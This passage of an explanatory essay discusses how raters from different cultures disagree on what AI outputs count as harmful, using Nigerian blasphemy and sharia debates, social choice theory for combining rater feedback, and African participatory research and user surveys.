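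Demographics alone reduced the unexplained differences between raters by about 5%. Adding zone reduced them by a further 4.64% on average, so roughly nine-tenths remained. Knowing where raters come from helps a little in explaining their ratings, much as knowing ethnicity does for survey answers.

Saakyan and colleagues also divided countries into four quadrants by whether their values were more traditional or secular and whether they prioritized security or self-expression. In most datasets, about 10% of items were probably harmful in the view of only one quadrant, so a platform whose raters all came from the other three would have passed them as safe. The estimate is fragile because a quadrant needed only three raters and the threshold was a probability of 0.5. If two of the three called an item harmful, the researchers' formula would give a 0.69 probability that most people in the quadrant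 agreed. With a stricter threshold of 0.7, the share of such items fell to about 3%.

Two of their examples show why adding more raters can't settle the matter. One comment attacked the Catholic Church, and all five raters from the traditional, self-expressive quadrant found it harmful, while none of the eight from the secular, self-expressive quadrant did. Another praised Uganda for fighting homosexuality, and 11 of 15 raters from the secular, self-expressive quadrant found it harmful, compared with one of five from the secular quadrant that puts security first. A platform would delete both comments if it removed whatever any group found harmful, and keep both if it required every group to agree.

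Giving each group a veto would be especially risky in Nigeria. Many people in Kano may have been sincerely offended by Sharif-Aminu's song lyrics, but a rule that protected them would have silenced him. Rights therefore have to limit what any majority, national or local, can decide. In April 2025 the court of the Economic Community of West African States ruled that Kano's blasphemy provisions were inconsistent with Nigeria's regional and international obligations, according to EUAA's *Blasphemy laws*. Jannamike (2026), in *Islamic leaders push back on US call to scrap Sharia, blasphemy laws*, reports that some Nigerian Islamic leaders see outside pressure to repeal such laws as a threat to national sovereignty. The musician's case remains open after Nigeria's Supreme Court postponed his hearing indefinitely in June 2026, according to *Yahaya Sharif-Aminu challenges Blasphemy Laws at the Supreme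 Court of Nigeria*, a page by ADF International, which supports his appeal.

The cultural zones are too coarse to help with such a case because they group everyone in a country together, so Nigerian Muslims and Christians would count as the same kind of rater. Models could not easily substitute for the missing people either. The four small models that Saakyan and colleagues tested did not reliably predict how each quadrant would rate an item, though fine-tuned models helped somewhat in finding items that people should check.

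### Who should decide

Social choice theory studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, as voting rules do. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that developers should use this theory to decide which people give feedback, what kind they give, and how to combine their responses.

The choice of whose views to count can determine the result, whichever formula is used to combine them. A large majority of Nigerian Muslims favours sharia for Muslims, but support could be much lower among all Nigerians. The case for asking only Muslims is good for voluntary panels that handle Muslim marriages, but much weaker for criminal courts run with public money.

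The method of combining raters' answers also matters. Suppose 60% of raters rank having no religious courts first, religious family courts second, and religious family and criminal courts third. The other 40% rank family courts first, family and criminal courts second, and no courts third. In a direct vote, no courts would beat family courts by 60 to 40. But developers often train a reward model on raters' choices between pairs of answers. If every pair came up equally often, family courts would win 70% of their comparisons and no courts 60%, so training would favor family courts. If the least popular option, family and criminal courts, were removed, training would favor having no religious courts.

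A developer could therefore change the model's answer just by changing which alternatives raters see. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys the conditions under which training methods provably break fairness rules of this general kind. The theory doesn't determine which rule is right for sharia in Nigeria, but it can make a developer state the rule openly, so that Nigerians can object to it.

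Users' complaints are another source of guidance. Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025), in *Alignment Debt*, surveyed 411 users of AI tools, 282 in Kenya and 129 in Nigeria, about the problems they had. Of the 385 whose answers fitted the study's categories, 51.9% reported a cultural or linguistic problem. The most common was that the tool misunderstood their accent or language (29.0%), followed by a lack of cultural awareness (21.2%).

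Oyemike and colleagues want developers to judge fairness partly by how much extra work a system leaves to its users. By that standard, an answer based on the national average burdens minorities, who have to correct it, while an answer that presents a range of views gives everyone a little more to read. The survey can't show which people would prefer, because it didn't ask whether answers should reflect a country, a group or the individual. It also provides little evidence about older or rural users, since 95% of respondents were under 35 and 85% were educated beyond secondary school.

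African researchers have gone further on who should define harm. Le Beux and colleagues, most of them at a design company in Dakar, argue that more African communities must take part in deciding what counts as a stereotype. Their volunteers, recruited through social media and personal networks, were mostly urban, which shows how easily an open invitation can reach only a narrow group. SAFARI's researchers instead worked with two organisations in Africa, set quotas for the main ethnic groups, and interviewed people by telephone in the language they preferred. SAFARI's closest Latin American counterpart is HESEIA, by Ivetta and colleagues (2025), which also involved local communities in collecting stereotypes.

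Even careful participatory research can lose some of what participants mean. Most of SAFARI's interviewers wrote the answers down in English, and professional linguists later translated them back. The interviewers noticed that a stereotype often sounded less offensive in English than it had on the telephone. Participants could say what was offensive, but the developers of the six models were free to decide what to do about it.
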